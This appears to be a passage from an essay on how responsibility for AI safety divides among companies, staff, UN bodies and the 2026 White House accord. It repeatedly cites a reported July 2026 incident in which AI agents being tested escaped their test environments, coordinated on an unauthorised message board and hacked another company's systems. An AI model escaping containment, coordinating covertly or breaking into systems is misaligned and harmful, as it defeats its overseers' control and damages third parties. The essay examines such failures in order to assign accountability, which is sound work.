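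Firms also know things that nobody else does. Persson and Hedlund compare two social media companies. In 2021 Twitter published a study of millions of tweets, which found that its algorithm amplified political content, and the right more than the left. That autumn Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, testified that Facebook had known about harm from its own algorithms and misled the public about it. Persson and Hedlund credit Twitter with taking forward-looking responsibility, but note that Haugen's testimony is not proof. Twitter deserves some credit, though disclosing the problem was easier than fixing it would be.

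A product can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. For example, an algorithm that shows people what they like may keep them on a website but also keep them from seeing other opinions. A company is reckless if it knows of an unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, and negligent if it doesn't know of the risk but should have. If regulators punish only recklessness, they give firms a reason not to test their products, since a firm that never looks for a danger can't be accused of ignoring it. A firm's first duty therefore has to be to find out whether its products are dangerous.

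The duty also has to continue after release. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three aspects of responsibility: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to give good reasons for one's conduct. She says discussion of AI has concentrated on authorship and liability, and to some extent on justification. The duty of care may matter more than the other two for a product that people will use for years in ways its makers never planned.

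A firm that profits from a risk has a further reason to pay for precautions, because those who gain from a risk should normally bear its costs. Its profit is also a reason to be cautious about what it says about safety. A company that will earn billions if a product is safe is badly placed to judge whether it is, even if its staff are honest.

### Staff and outside experts

Employees are not automatically to blame for everything their organisation does. Miller would excuse those who either know nothing about a decision or cannot influence it. A mailroom worker may meet both conditions, while a cleaner who overhears the board talking knows about the decision but cannot influence it. Because cars are useful, she also thinks it is not wrong to join a car company even though cars can kill people, unless that company has a bad record.

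Her point about cars is harder to apply to a technology that might either cure diseases or cause a catastrophe. People who have thought carefully about such a technology disagree on whether working on it is admirable or reckless. It seems better to judge the people who work on it by what they do in the job. A scientist who tests for dangers and reports them honestly contributes something different from a colleague who makes the product more powerful, even though the same company pays them both.

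Persson and Hedlund argue that technical experts on AI have larger duties than most people because they understand the technology and can shape it. These experts should make a reasonable effort to foresee harmful side effects, even if neither the law nor their manager requires it. One programmer may see only a small part of a system, so Persson and Hedlund suggest that the profession as a whole could have the duty, since its members together know much more. But a profession without a decision procedure can't consider its duties. In practice, each expert should share what they know with others who hold different pieces, and professional associations should make this easy.

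Outside experts who advise an international body also have to think about what will happen if they are wrong. Persson and Hedlund take this idea from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who applies it to scientists. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a new microbe can't spread between people. That might be enough to recommend a further experiment in a secure laboratory, but not nearly enough to tell governments that the microbe is harmless if a mistake could kill a million people. The expert should give governments the 95% figure, explain it, and let them decide how much risk to accept. If experts made that decision themselves, giving them more responsibility would also give them power over other people's lives that nobody had granted them.

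Employees who discover a serious danger can first object internally and, if that fails, refuse to do the work. A refusal may achieve little if the company can easily find someone else, but it avoids direct complicity. Refusing as a group may achieve more. A company can often replace one engineer but not fifty, and each of the fifty can offer to refuse if the others do. On the panel of seven, by contrast, each opponent could excuse their own vote by pointing to the other four.

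Resignation is a harder choice. Suppose a safety tester thinks she has a 10% chance of delaying a dangerous release if she stays, and a 2% chance if she leaves and explains why in public. She should probably stay. However, someone who likes her job and salary is likely to overestimate her influence, and can go on doing so for years. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as a release that had failed her own tests, and telling a friend who will remind her.

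Employees can be justified in disclosing a danger to outsiders when it is serious and internal complaints have failed or would take too long. Haugen said she decided to leave Facebook after it dissolved her team, which worked on the company's effects on civic life. It is usually best to go to a regulator first, since a regulator can demand more documents and keep dangerous details secret. If there is no regulator, or the regulator does nothing, telling the public may be the only option left. Speaking out can end a career, so it is unfair to expect it of every employee. Senior staff with savings and good prospects elsewhere have a much weaker excuse for staying silent than a junior colleague whose right to live in the country depends on the job.

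### What people inside AI development think

In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) used qualitative interviews to ask people who influence AI how they would divide responsibility for keeping it safe and democratic. The interviewees came from research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. Their answers varied, but influence was an important basis for assigning responsibility. Several also thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require.

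Interviews like these can show how people reason, but not how common each opinion is. The interviewees' view that influence creates duties is still notable, because they have influence and so would bear some of those duties themselves. A sceptic might answer that this view also gives them a reason to keep their influence. Their interest in concrete measures is useful either way, since a company can agree that it is "responsible for safety" without agreeing to do anything in particular.

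Suppose many employees of an AI company come to doubt that it can safely release its strongest model, because they found the model hard to control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop.

Managers who have heard doubts about a model's safety from the people testing it can't later say that nobody could have known. Such concerns don't prove that the model is too dangerous, but managers have a duty to find out whether the doubts are well founded before a release makes them harder to act on.

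The company might respond by keeping the model for internal use only. That would protect the public from some misuse, but a model can still do damage outside the company during internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems. Anyone who decides that a model is too dangerous to release therefore also has to consider whether it is safe to run internally.

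The employees' duties depend on their jobs and on what they believe. A researcher who has seen a model escape its controls should make sure a full account reaches someone with the power to stop the work, and should go outside the company if nobody responds. A researcher who thinks the problem is fixable can reasonably stay to fix it, but staying is much harder to defend for someone who thinks training should stop and still works every day to make the next model more powerful. The fact that someone else would take the job is not enough to justify staying, for the same reason that a fifth vote against the warning did not excuse the other four.

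## Blame, repair and reform

A court can imprison a guilty official but not an organization such as WHO. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English judge, said that a corporation "has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked". Erskine quotes him in *Responding to "Delinquent" Institutions* (BISA News, 2005), her report on a workshop about what to do with institutions that neglect their duties.

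She distinguishes emotional responses to a failure, such as guilt, remorse and shame, from practical ones, such as compensation, apology, reform and punishment. In her view, an institution's members can feel guilty about what it did, but the institution can't. Gilbert would disagree, but this makes little difference to most victims, because they can check whether an organisation has paid them but not whether it feels remorse.

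Holding a body responsible is useful even when nobody can punish it, because finding out what it did wrong shows victims where to take their claims and governments what to repair. This is a reason to disagree with Lang, who told the workshop that "punishment is the reason for talking about responsibility".

### When the body is the right target

Erskine thinks an institution itself can deserve blame when its failure is best described at the institutional level. One way to apply this is to ask whether other competent people working under the same rules would probably have made the same mistake. A panel deserves the blame if it missed a danger because its rules scattered the evidence among seven offices, since replacing the staff would not have helped. But if a director hid a memo to protect a friend, the director deserves the blame.

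Often both are to blame. Kirsten Ainley, another workshop participant, would direct the response at a small "executive group", because only human beings have emotions. This makes sense if the executives created the faulty rules or knew about them, but it is unfair to those who have only recently arrived.

Erskine does not count an institution as delinquent if it lacked the means to do its duty, so the right response is usually to provide those means. If an inspectorate had to check 25 laboratories but had the money to check only 20, it would have an excuse for missing five, though not for missing the five most dangerous.

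### How punishment reaches blameless people

Erskine raised three concerns about punishing institutions in *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls* (2010), which *How to Punish Collective Agents* summarises:

- Guilt by association means blaming every member of a group for what some members did.
- Overspill means side effects on other people, inside or outside the institution.
- Misdirected harm means that a burden intended for the institution falls on its individual members instead.

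*How to Punish Collective Agents* sets aside guilt by association, because its concern is wrongs committed by the institution itself. It also sets aside overspill, because all punishment has side effects, as when imprisoning a father hurts his children. To avoid misdirected harm, it proposes enforced reform, which overrides the institution's will and limits its independence without targeting any individual. It would also punish individuals for their own part in the failure. Powerful people and those who had publicly promised to act would usually be the most liable, the latter because others may have relied on their promises.

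The reply about overspill is inadequate because the father has a handful of dependants, while an agency that watches for epidemics may protect billions of people. According to BISA News, Lyn Dobson said at the workshop that punishing an institution may be self-defeating because it harms the people the institution serves. Enforced reform avoids much of this harm, but someone must have the power to enforce it. Member states can rewrite the mandate of most organisations, but the Security Council's permanent members can veto any change to the Charter.

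### Whom a budget cut punishes

The panel in the earlier example cut the risk of a disaster from 10% to 7% with its warnings. Suppose it misses one warning, and its donors punish it by cutting its budget by 30%. If its effect shrinks in proportion, it will cut the risk only to 7.9%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, that means 9,000 more expected deaths. The panel would have to become about 43% more effective per dollar to make up for the cut.

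Hardly any of the burden of a funding cut falls on people who deserve it. The director who ignored the evidence may have retired. The junior staff who lose their jobs may have joined after the mistake, and the people living near the danger lose some of their protection. The donors save money, so the cut rewards any donor that pressed the panel to stay silent. The cut also gives the panel an excuse for its next failure, because it will then have too little money to do its job properly.

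A funding cut can be justified if it stops something harmful, such as a careless certification scheme, or if the money goes to another body that does the same job better. The threat of a cut might also make officials more careful, but they will not take it seriously if they know the donors have no other body to do the work.

### Public blame, apology and abolition

Public blame is easy to impose and requires no court, but it can be a severe punishment for an advisory body, whose influence depends on people taking it seriously. One workshop participant, Howard Adelman, defined the punishment of institutions as "de-legitimisation". A state with an army can survive a loss of legitimacy much more easily than a panel can. Critics who want to keep the panel should therefore say which decision was wrong and what would have been better, rather than declare the whole panel worthless.

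If institutions can't feel remorse, their apologies are valuable for what they admit and promise. A good apology describes what the body did, accepts that this was wrong, and specifies what the victims will receive and who will pay. The UN's apology to Haiti was weakest on what victims would receive and who would pay.

Governments can also take away part of a body's mandate. If an agency investigates well but certifies carelessly, they can give certification to someone else and leave the rest of its mandate unchanged.

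Frances Harbour compared abolishing an organisation, or completely reconstituting it, to capital punishment. Abolition may be right if the body does more harm than good, but it can leave victims with nobody to claim from and scatter the staff who know what went wrong. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) argues that organisations respond to crises in other ways besides surviving or closing, including inertia. An inert body can be worse than none if governments think its existence means they don't need a replacement.

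### Whether an organisation can learn

In *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Possibility of Institutional Learning* (2020), Erskine asks whether such organisations can learn from moral failure as people can. She defines learning as change that is deliberate, internal, transformative and peaceful (that is, uncoerced). If a panel warns earlier only because its new chair is impatient, the change is not deliberate. If a donor rewrites the panel's procedures, the change is not internal, and if the panel only renames its reports, the change is not transformative.

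Enforced reform does not count as learning under this definition. It may still be worth having, because good inspections protect people near a dangerous laboratory whatever made the inspectorate improve. But a body that reforms only under threat will probably need another threat to fix the next fault, which a body able to learn might find by itself. A reform that member states demand can count as learning only if the organisation includes those states as well as its staff, since otherwise the demand comes from outside.

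A body may not learn from a mistake even if its staff do. Suppose an official sees a warning go out too late and resolves never to wait for consensus again. If she is the only one who changes, the body loses the lesson when she retires. The body has learned if it changes its rules so that a successor who has never heard of the incident also acts sooner. To do this, it needs a way to examine its own procedures, the authority to change them, and records that remain after their authors leave.

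*NATO's Lessons in Crisis*, which draws on interviews and an experiment with 120 senior NATO officials, argues that international organisations' formal systems for learning often discourage people from reporting errors. Officials then share what they know through informal networks. This helps the networks' members, but the knowledge can easily disappear when those officials move on.

Poor learning is especially damaging to advisory bodies because they have no coercive power and little to offer besides competence. Kuo (2023) explains in *Governing With Limited Learning Capacity?* that one defence of international organisations' authority is that they know what they are doing, and that their recent responses to crises have cast doubt on this.

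A report entitled "Lessons Learned" is weak evidence that a body has learned from its failure. The evidence is much stronger if the body identified a faulty procedure, changed it, and then acted differently in a similar case under different staff. WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. In 2020, under a new Director-General, it declared one over COVID-19 25 days after first alerting governments. The shorter delay may be a sign of learning, but COVID-19 also spread much faster, and outside reviewers had pressed WHO to reform.

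If a technology has never caused a disaster, there may be no second case to observe. A body could instead run drills in which an outsider gives staff a realistic but invented file about a dangerous experiment and records how long they take to raise the alarm. The outsider could repeat the drill a few years later with new staff and a different file.

### What the law requires

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations in 2011. According to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, the Assembly took note of them that December, which did not make them a treaty. The Commission concedes in its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) that the articles don't necessarily have as much authority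 as its articles on states, because there is so little practice to base them on.

Under the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (Centre for International Law, 2011), an organisation is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach, make full reparation and, where necessary, guarantee not to repeat it. If neither restoring the earlier situation nor paying money can make good the whole injury, it must offer another remedy, such as a formal apology, in a form that does not humiliate the organisation.

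Membership alone does not make a state responsible. A member state is responsible if it accepted responsibility towards the victims or led them to rely on it, but the presumption is that victims must first seek reparation from the organisation. A state can also be responsible if it knowingly helped the organisation to do wrong, controlled or coerced it, or used it to evade its own obligations.

This means victims may go uncompensated if the organisation has no money. The International Law Commission warns that reparation will be at risk unless there is a budget line for it. While the Commission was drafting the articles, Belarus suggested that members might have to pay compensation when an organisation's work involved dangerous resources. Iran thought that most of the burden should fall on members whose role in decisions had contributed to the injury. A treaty on a dangerous technology would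 benefit from combining the two suggestions.

A further obstacle is immunity, which protects organisations from national courts so that no country can paralyse one by letting its judges overrule it. On 29 May 2026 the Commission adopted on first reading draft guidelines on disputes involving international organisations (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). The chair of the drafting committee explained that immunity "is to be respected", but that organisations should also offer private parties another effective way to settle disputes, such as arbitration (Fife, *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, 2026). They would not have to waive immunity.

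A month earlier, Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the Commission, had objected that the draft guidelines did too little about the particular difficulties private parties face in getting justice. The committee later added that the parties should take account of any disparity between them. The guidelines are still recommendations, and an organisation that ignores them will face no penalty.

Legal and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. The articles create no duty to warn, so a panel that stays silent breaks no law unless some other rule required it to speak, but it may still deserve a great deal of blame. A state that votes against a warning in accordance with the organisation's rules is not legally responsible for that vote alone, but it may be morally responsible for the silence. Conversely, an organisation can be legally responsible for an official who disobeyed its instructions,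 even if it had trained and supervised him properly. It seems fair to make the organisation pay in that case, but not to resent it.

They differ on funding too. Under the articles, a state may withhold money it owes an organisation only to make the organisation meet its obligations, not to punish it, and must try to avoid disrupting its work. The articles do not prohibit a state from ending a voluntary contribution, even if this harms many blameless people.

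### Rules for designing a body

Many of these problems are easier to prevent when governments create a body than to resolve after a disaster. Each rule below addresses a failure or excuse discussed earlier, and each has a drawback.

A body's founding text should specify who must issue a warning, on what evidence and how soon. For example, the chair might have 30 days to issue a warning once half the panel's experts put the yearly risk of a disaster above 1%. Nobody could then say that warning was someone else's job. But a chair who fears blame may warn too often, and some warnings could help people misuse the technology. The rule should therefore require every warning to include a probability and allow the chair to warn governments privately.

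International bodies should record how each member voted and why, because without a record every government can claim afterwards that it wanted to act. The record should also include proposals that members withdrew because someone threatened a veto. But delegates compromise less easily when people at home are watching, and they may move the real bargaining to private meetings. Publishing votes immediately and the full discussion after five years would reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

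Collins's committee could not consider a point outside its remit, however important. A body can avoid this by giving members, staff and the people it affects the right to raise moral and scientific objections and to receive a written answer to each. This takes time, and a firm that wants to delay a decision could submit hundreds of objections. The body could answer similar objections together and issue urgent warnings before it has finished answering.

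**Powers that match duties.** A body that must report on laboratories needs the right to enter them. If governments won't grant that right, they should narrow the duty and say publicly that nobody is inspecting. Governments may well prefer the narrower duty, so requiring powers to match duties could produce a more honest body that protects fewer people. Stronger powers also carry risks, since inspectors can leak trade secrets or abuse their access. The body also needs to be able to compensate its victims. If an inspectorate sets aside $1 million of its $50 million budget each year for compensation, and each inspection costs $2 million, it loses one inspection every two years.

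To address the problem of punishing useful institutions, Dobson proposed having several that could substitute for one another. A body's founding text could name a successor to take over its records, unfinished warnings and debts if it closed. Governments could then abolish a failing body without leaving a gap. But they could also more easily abolish one for criticising them, so closure should require a large majority and published reasons. Keeping a successor ready also means paying some people to duplicate work.

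**Protected disclosure for staff.** Employees need a way to report errors to someone outside their chain of command, and protection from dismissal if they do so in good faith. This is especially important if official learning systems discourage such reports. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them can hurt innocent colleagues. Staff may also write less down if they worry about who will read it, which would weaken the records the body needs to learn from.

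A small panel could not afford to follow all six rules in full. It should probably begin with the duty to warn and the requirement to record reasons, which cost little and make it easier to tell whether the panel or a government failed.

### Whether responsibility without power creates a scapegoat

Governments might find a powerless body convenient because they can blame it when something goes wrong. *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* (2020) observes that in the first months of COVID-19, intergovernmental organisations attracted blame while narrow or short-term interests came first. It relates this to an old design problem: such organisations must be accountable to their member states but also insulated from them. An agency that needs the same governments to renew its budget every year will hesitate to contradict them when they blame it. A five-year budget would make it more willing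 to speak up, but also make a bad director harder to control.

A body becomes a scapegoat when people blame it for failing to do something that only others could have done. Suppose a panel could have removed three percentage points of a 10% risk by speaking up but stayed silent, while the national government could have removed all ten by closing a laboratory. If the government already knew of the danger, it is answerable for all ten, whatever the panel did. The panel's silence excuses the government only if the government reasonably relied on the panel for information.

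The public may still blame the panel rather than the governments, because one named body is an easier target than twenty ministries. The panel can make this harder by publishing each year which powers it requested and which governments refused. A minister who blames the panel after a disaster should then have to say which of its existing powers the panel failed to use.

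## Judging the international AI bodies proposed and in place

By December 2026, three of the four types of body described at the start had an example in AI. The United Nations has an expert panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The fourth type, an intergovernmental organisation, has only been proposed. It would inspect AI laboratories much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

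| Body | Moral agent? | Powers | What it can foresee | Who authorised it | Fitting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Probably, with a narrow remit | Study, publish, warn | A lot, since assessing AI is its job | The General Assembly, though members speak for themselves | Publish quickly, and name who made which decisions |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Only those of the governments that attend | Whatever those governments know | The General Assembly | None of its own; each government should make offers and answer them |
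| Proposed inspectorate | Yes, if governments create it | Depends on the treaty | Depends on its access to laboratories | Its member states | None yet; states should negotiate, or explain what they will do instead |
| White House accord | No, at least so far | Only those of the signatories | Each company knows its own test results | The president and six company leaders | Each company should keep its promises and object when others don't |

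### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report and shorter briefs, which can inform policy but not prescribe it. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

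The panel probably passes Collins's test for a group agent, as the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board does, because its members publish as a body. The ban on prescribing policy casts doubt on whether the panel is a moral agent, since Collins requires that members be free to raise moral reasons. But the ban limits only what the panel recommends, so members can still consider how many people a danger threatens when they decide what to study and how soon to publish.

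The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. This was the report's central warning. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, could pursue it and ran in an environment that didn't stop it. He said all three conditions had now occurred in a real system.

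The panel spoke out promptly, producing the brief in about two months and releasing it unedited while world leaders were gathering in New York. It was also careful about the evidence. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax either. A government might still want to know how likely the panel thinks such a loss is, and the press release gives no figure.

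Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different accusation, based on changes in official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The panel's preliminary report omits it, describing machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning objectives or the people who set them.

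Salvaggio fears that policymakers everywhere will adopt this blind spot, because they use the UN's assessment as a reference. He thinks that focusing on what a system can do distracts from asking who built it to do that. He also argues that warnings of catastrophe give the industry free advertising.

The definition alone is weak evidence. A dictionary can define a car without mentioning manufacturers, and readers still know that people design cars. Salvaggio himself quotes a sensible passage from the same report, which attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The point about advertising is irrelevant to whether the warnings are true, and the panel would be wrong to withhold a true warning because it makes a company's product sound impressive.

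His charge fits the September press release better. It includes the statement that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but doesn't identify who overlooked them. UN officials used similar grammar when they wrote that cholera had "emerged" in Haiti. Few readers will be misled, since the press release makes clear that the agents were being evaluated at OpenAI. But the ban on prescribing policy doesn't excuse the vagueness, because identifying which team skipped which precaution is a finding of fact. If the panel cannot find out, it should say who has the information and whether the panel requested it.

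### Whether the Global Dialogue decides anything

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. GDN Online reported that it was intended to discuss how to set rules, not to produce a treaty. The second will meet in New York in May 2027 and will have the panel's next annual report to draw on.

On Collins's account, five friends at the beach form a group agent because each of them will go along with the group's choice of lunch. The Dialogue is not an agent on this account, because the governments in Geneva had not agreed to go along with any joint decision and could go home after two days of talks with their policies unchanged. It falls even further short of Erskine's account. If AI causes a disaster in 2030, there will be no point in blaming the Dialogue for failing to prevent it.

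One can still blame the governments that attend. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reproduces António Guterres's opening remarks, in which he complained of an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" but did not say who was running it. A meeting open to every country is one way to seek consent, though from governments rather than the people affected, and only after the experiment has begun.

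The Dialogue can also make agreements easier to reach elsewhere. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes Guterres saying that safety "travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. A government could announce in New York that it will adopt a common test if five others do, and any delegation that ignores the offer will be answerable for that specific choice. Without offers like this, the Dialogue risks becoming what Floridi calls a substitute for binding rules.

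The Security Council, by contrast, can make binding decisions. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, called the meeting. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate that month. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

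These numbers measure attention, and governments also gave pandemics a lot of attention before 2019. The United States and China took opposite positions in the Council, and either can veto a resolution. But a veto would not excuse the Council for failing to hold another briefing or invite the companies to give evidence.

### Designs for an inspectorate

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. This body would inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards and restrict deployment. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager and colleagues, proposed an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI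 from uncertified countries. Under a third design, governments would do the most dangerous research in a shared laboratory.

These organisations would be responsible for different failures. An inspectorate would be at fault if it missed a danger that a careful inspector would have found. A certifier could do more harm, because a careless certificate would open foreign markets to a country whose laboratories were unsafe. A shared laboratory could cause the disaster itself, as the UN did in Haiti, so its founders should set aside money for victims before it opens.

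None of the designs solves the problem of weak powers. If IAEA inspectors find that a country has broken the rules, they report it to the agency's board, which can refer the matter to the Security Council. An AI inspectorate that copied this arrangement would depend on a Council where the two leading AI countries both have a veto. Trager and his colleagues avoid this dependence by relying on trade restrictions, which each country can impose without the Council's permission.

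At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted greater openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must also be accountable, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

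"Independent oversight" could mean inspectors with a right of entry or a committee that reads what companies choose to send it, and these would deserve very different amounts of trust. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit a deadline that somebody else announced. A Secretary-General can only propose a framework, so if none is in place by November 2027, the governments that refused to negotiate will bear more responsibility than the UN's staff.

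The United States is the main obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". There are respectable reasons for this position. A global body might let countries with no AI industry restrict those that have one, and a rival government might cheat while American companies obeyed. The United States has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it has not refused all cooperation.

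But an inspectorate would achieve much less if the United States refused to join. Suppose it halves the danger from every laboratory it can enter, and 60% of the danger comes from laboratories in countries that stay out. It would then reduce the total danger by only 20%, instead of 50%. The countries that stayed out would be responsible for the other 30 percentage points unless they achieved something similar on their own. So if a government says it can control its companies better than an international body could, it takes on a duty to control them.

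### The White House accord

The American government's own efforts include the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

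Someone who wants to complain about a broken promise needs to know who made it, and it isn't entirely clear which company Musk signed for. The Associated Press describes him as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) lists the social media platform X instead, and by December the White House was naming SpaceX.

The document is one page long and asks each company to take four steps:

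1. Set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
2. Create an internal team to check that the controls work.
3. Bring in an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently.
4. Give an independent committee of its board of directors the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The accord has no stated penalty. The companies declare in it that they are committed to the steps whether or not the law requires them, and that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called it a statement of principles containing voluntary commitments.

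A voluntary promise can be morally binding even if there is no penalty for breaking it. A man who promises to drive his neighbour to hospital on Friday, for example, is morally bound to turn up. A public promise about safety can bind a company more strongly, because it may lead governments to hold back from making laws and customers to trust a product.

The accord is limited by what companies promised in it. The Associated Press reports that companies were already taking some of these actions in some form, or had previously committed to them. A company already doing what it promised doesn't have to change anything. The accord also calls for "robust" internal controls but leaves each company to decide what is robust enough.

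The six companies agreed on dates at a meeting with government officials 65 days later, on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day.

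This is an improvement, since on 1 January anyone will be able to ask which companies have an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one and never receive a report. The order of the steps is also odd, because the auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due. The first reviews will be able to check little more than whether people have been hired and documents written.

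### A joint commitment or parallel promises

Whether the accord created a group that can itself be responsible depends on what the companies did when they signed. They might have formed a group agent, made a joint commitment that none of them can cancel alone, or made six similar promises at the same time.

The companies don't seem to have formed a group agent. That would require an agreed procedure for making decisions, and the accord contains no voting rule or other way to settle disagreements. It does contain a promise that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", and those meetings could produce such a procedure. If the companies start setting standards by majority vote and the outvoted ones comply, they will have become an agent on Collins's account, and perhaps on Erskine's if the arrangement lasts. The December meeting doesn't show that this has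 happened, because six companies can each accept the same date without agreeing to be outvoted on the next one.

The wording of the four steps suggests that the companies made the same promises separately. They wrote that "each" of them was committed, and Google can hire an auditor whatever Meta does. But no company can hold a meeting alone, so Gilbert would probably count at least the promise to meet as a joint commitment.

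A good test of whether the companies made a joint commitment is who would be entitled to complain if one of them broke it. Suppose Nvidia had no auditor by January. If the companies had only made parallel promises to the public, Anthropic could criticise Nvidia only as any member of the public could. Under a joint commitment, it could also complain that Nvidia had let it down, as John can complain when Alice abandons their shopping trip. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", so he seems to have had a joint commitment in mind. Johnson's word "voluntary" doesn't rule out a joint commitment, since John and Alice also agreed to their trip voluntarily.

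The companies' next actions will be better evidence than the accord's text of whether they see it as a joint commitment. If one of them misses a deadline and the other five demand an explanation, they are treating it as one. If the other five say nothing, they probably never thought they owed each other anything, and they may also be worried about drawing attention to their own records. Rivals are well placed to notice each other's failures, but each has a reason to be lenient if it expects to need leniency later.

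### The committee that Trump promised

On the day of the accord, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office.

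There is now an overseer, and the task force agreed with the companies on their deadlines. It is much less clear that the committee exists. Trump named four people, not ten, and his announcement did not present the task force as the committee he had promised. No separate committee is known to exist.

The task force's powers are uncertain as well. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump had not said what they would be. He did say that the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World", an aim that could conflict with telling an American company to slow down. After its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including model control and accountability. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that adopting its charter started a 120-day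 window. That window ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. If the task force then dissolves, there will have been little time to check whether the companies did what they promised.

The task force's members have powers in their ordinary posts, as some members of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board did. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised safeguards and never introduced them. A company that breaks the accord could therefore still be penalized, even though the accord itself sets no penalty. If the chairman had evidence of deception and didn't act on it, he can't excuse himself by saying that the task force was only a place for discussion.

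### The July 2026 incident, before and after

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of how responsibility divides between these parties. Many of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform.

OpenAI had by far the most control beforehand. It chose which agents to test, how to isolate them and how closely to watch them. It could also have foreseen the general danger, since researchers had long been warning about it. To compare the parties using made-up figures, suppose the chance of a serious breach that summer was 20%. It might have fallen to 1% with proper isolation, 8% with a law requiring outside checks on such tests, and 19.5% with a sharper warning from the UN panel. On these figures, OpenAI failed to remove 19 percentage points of risk, the government 12 and the panel half a point. These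 add up to more than 20 because the measures overlap, and the government's failure does not reduce OpenAI's.

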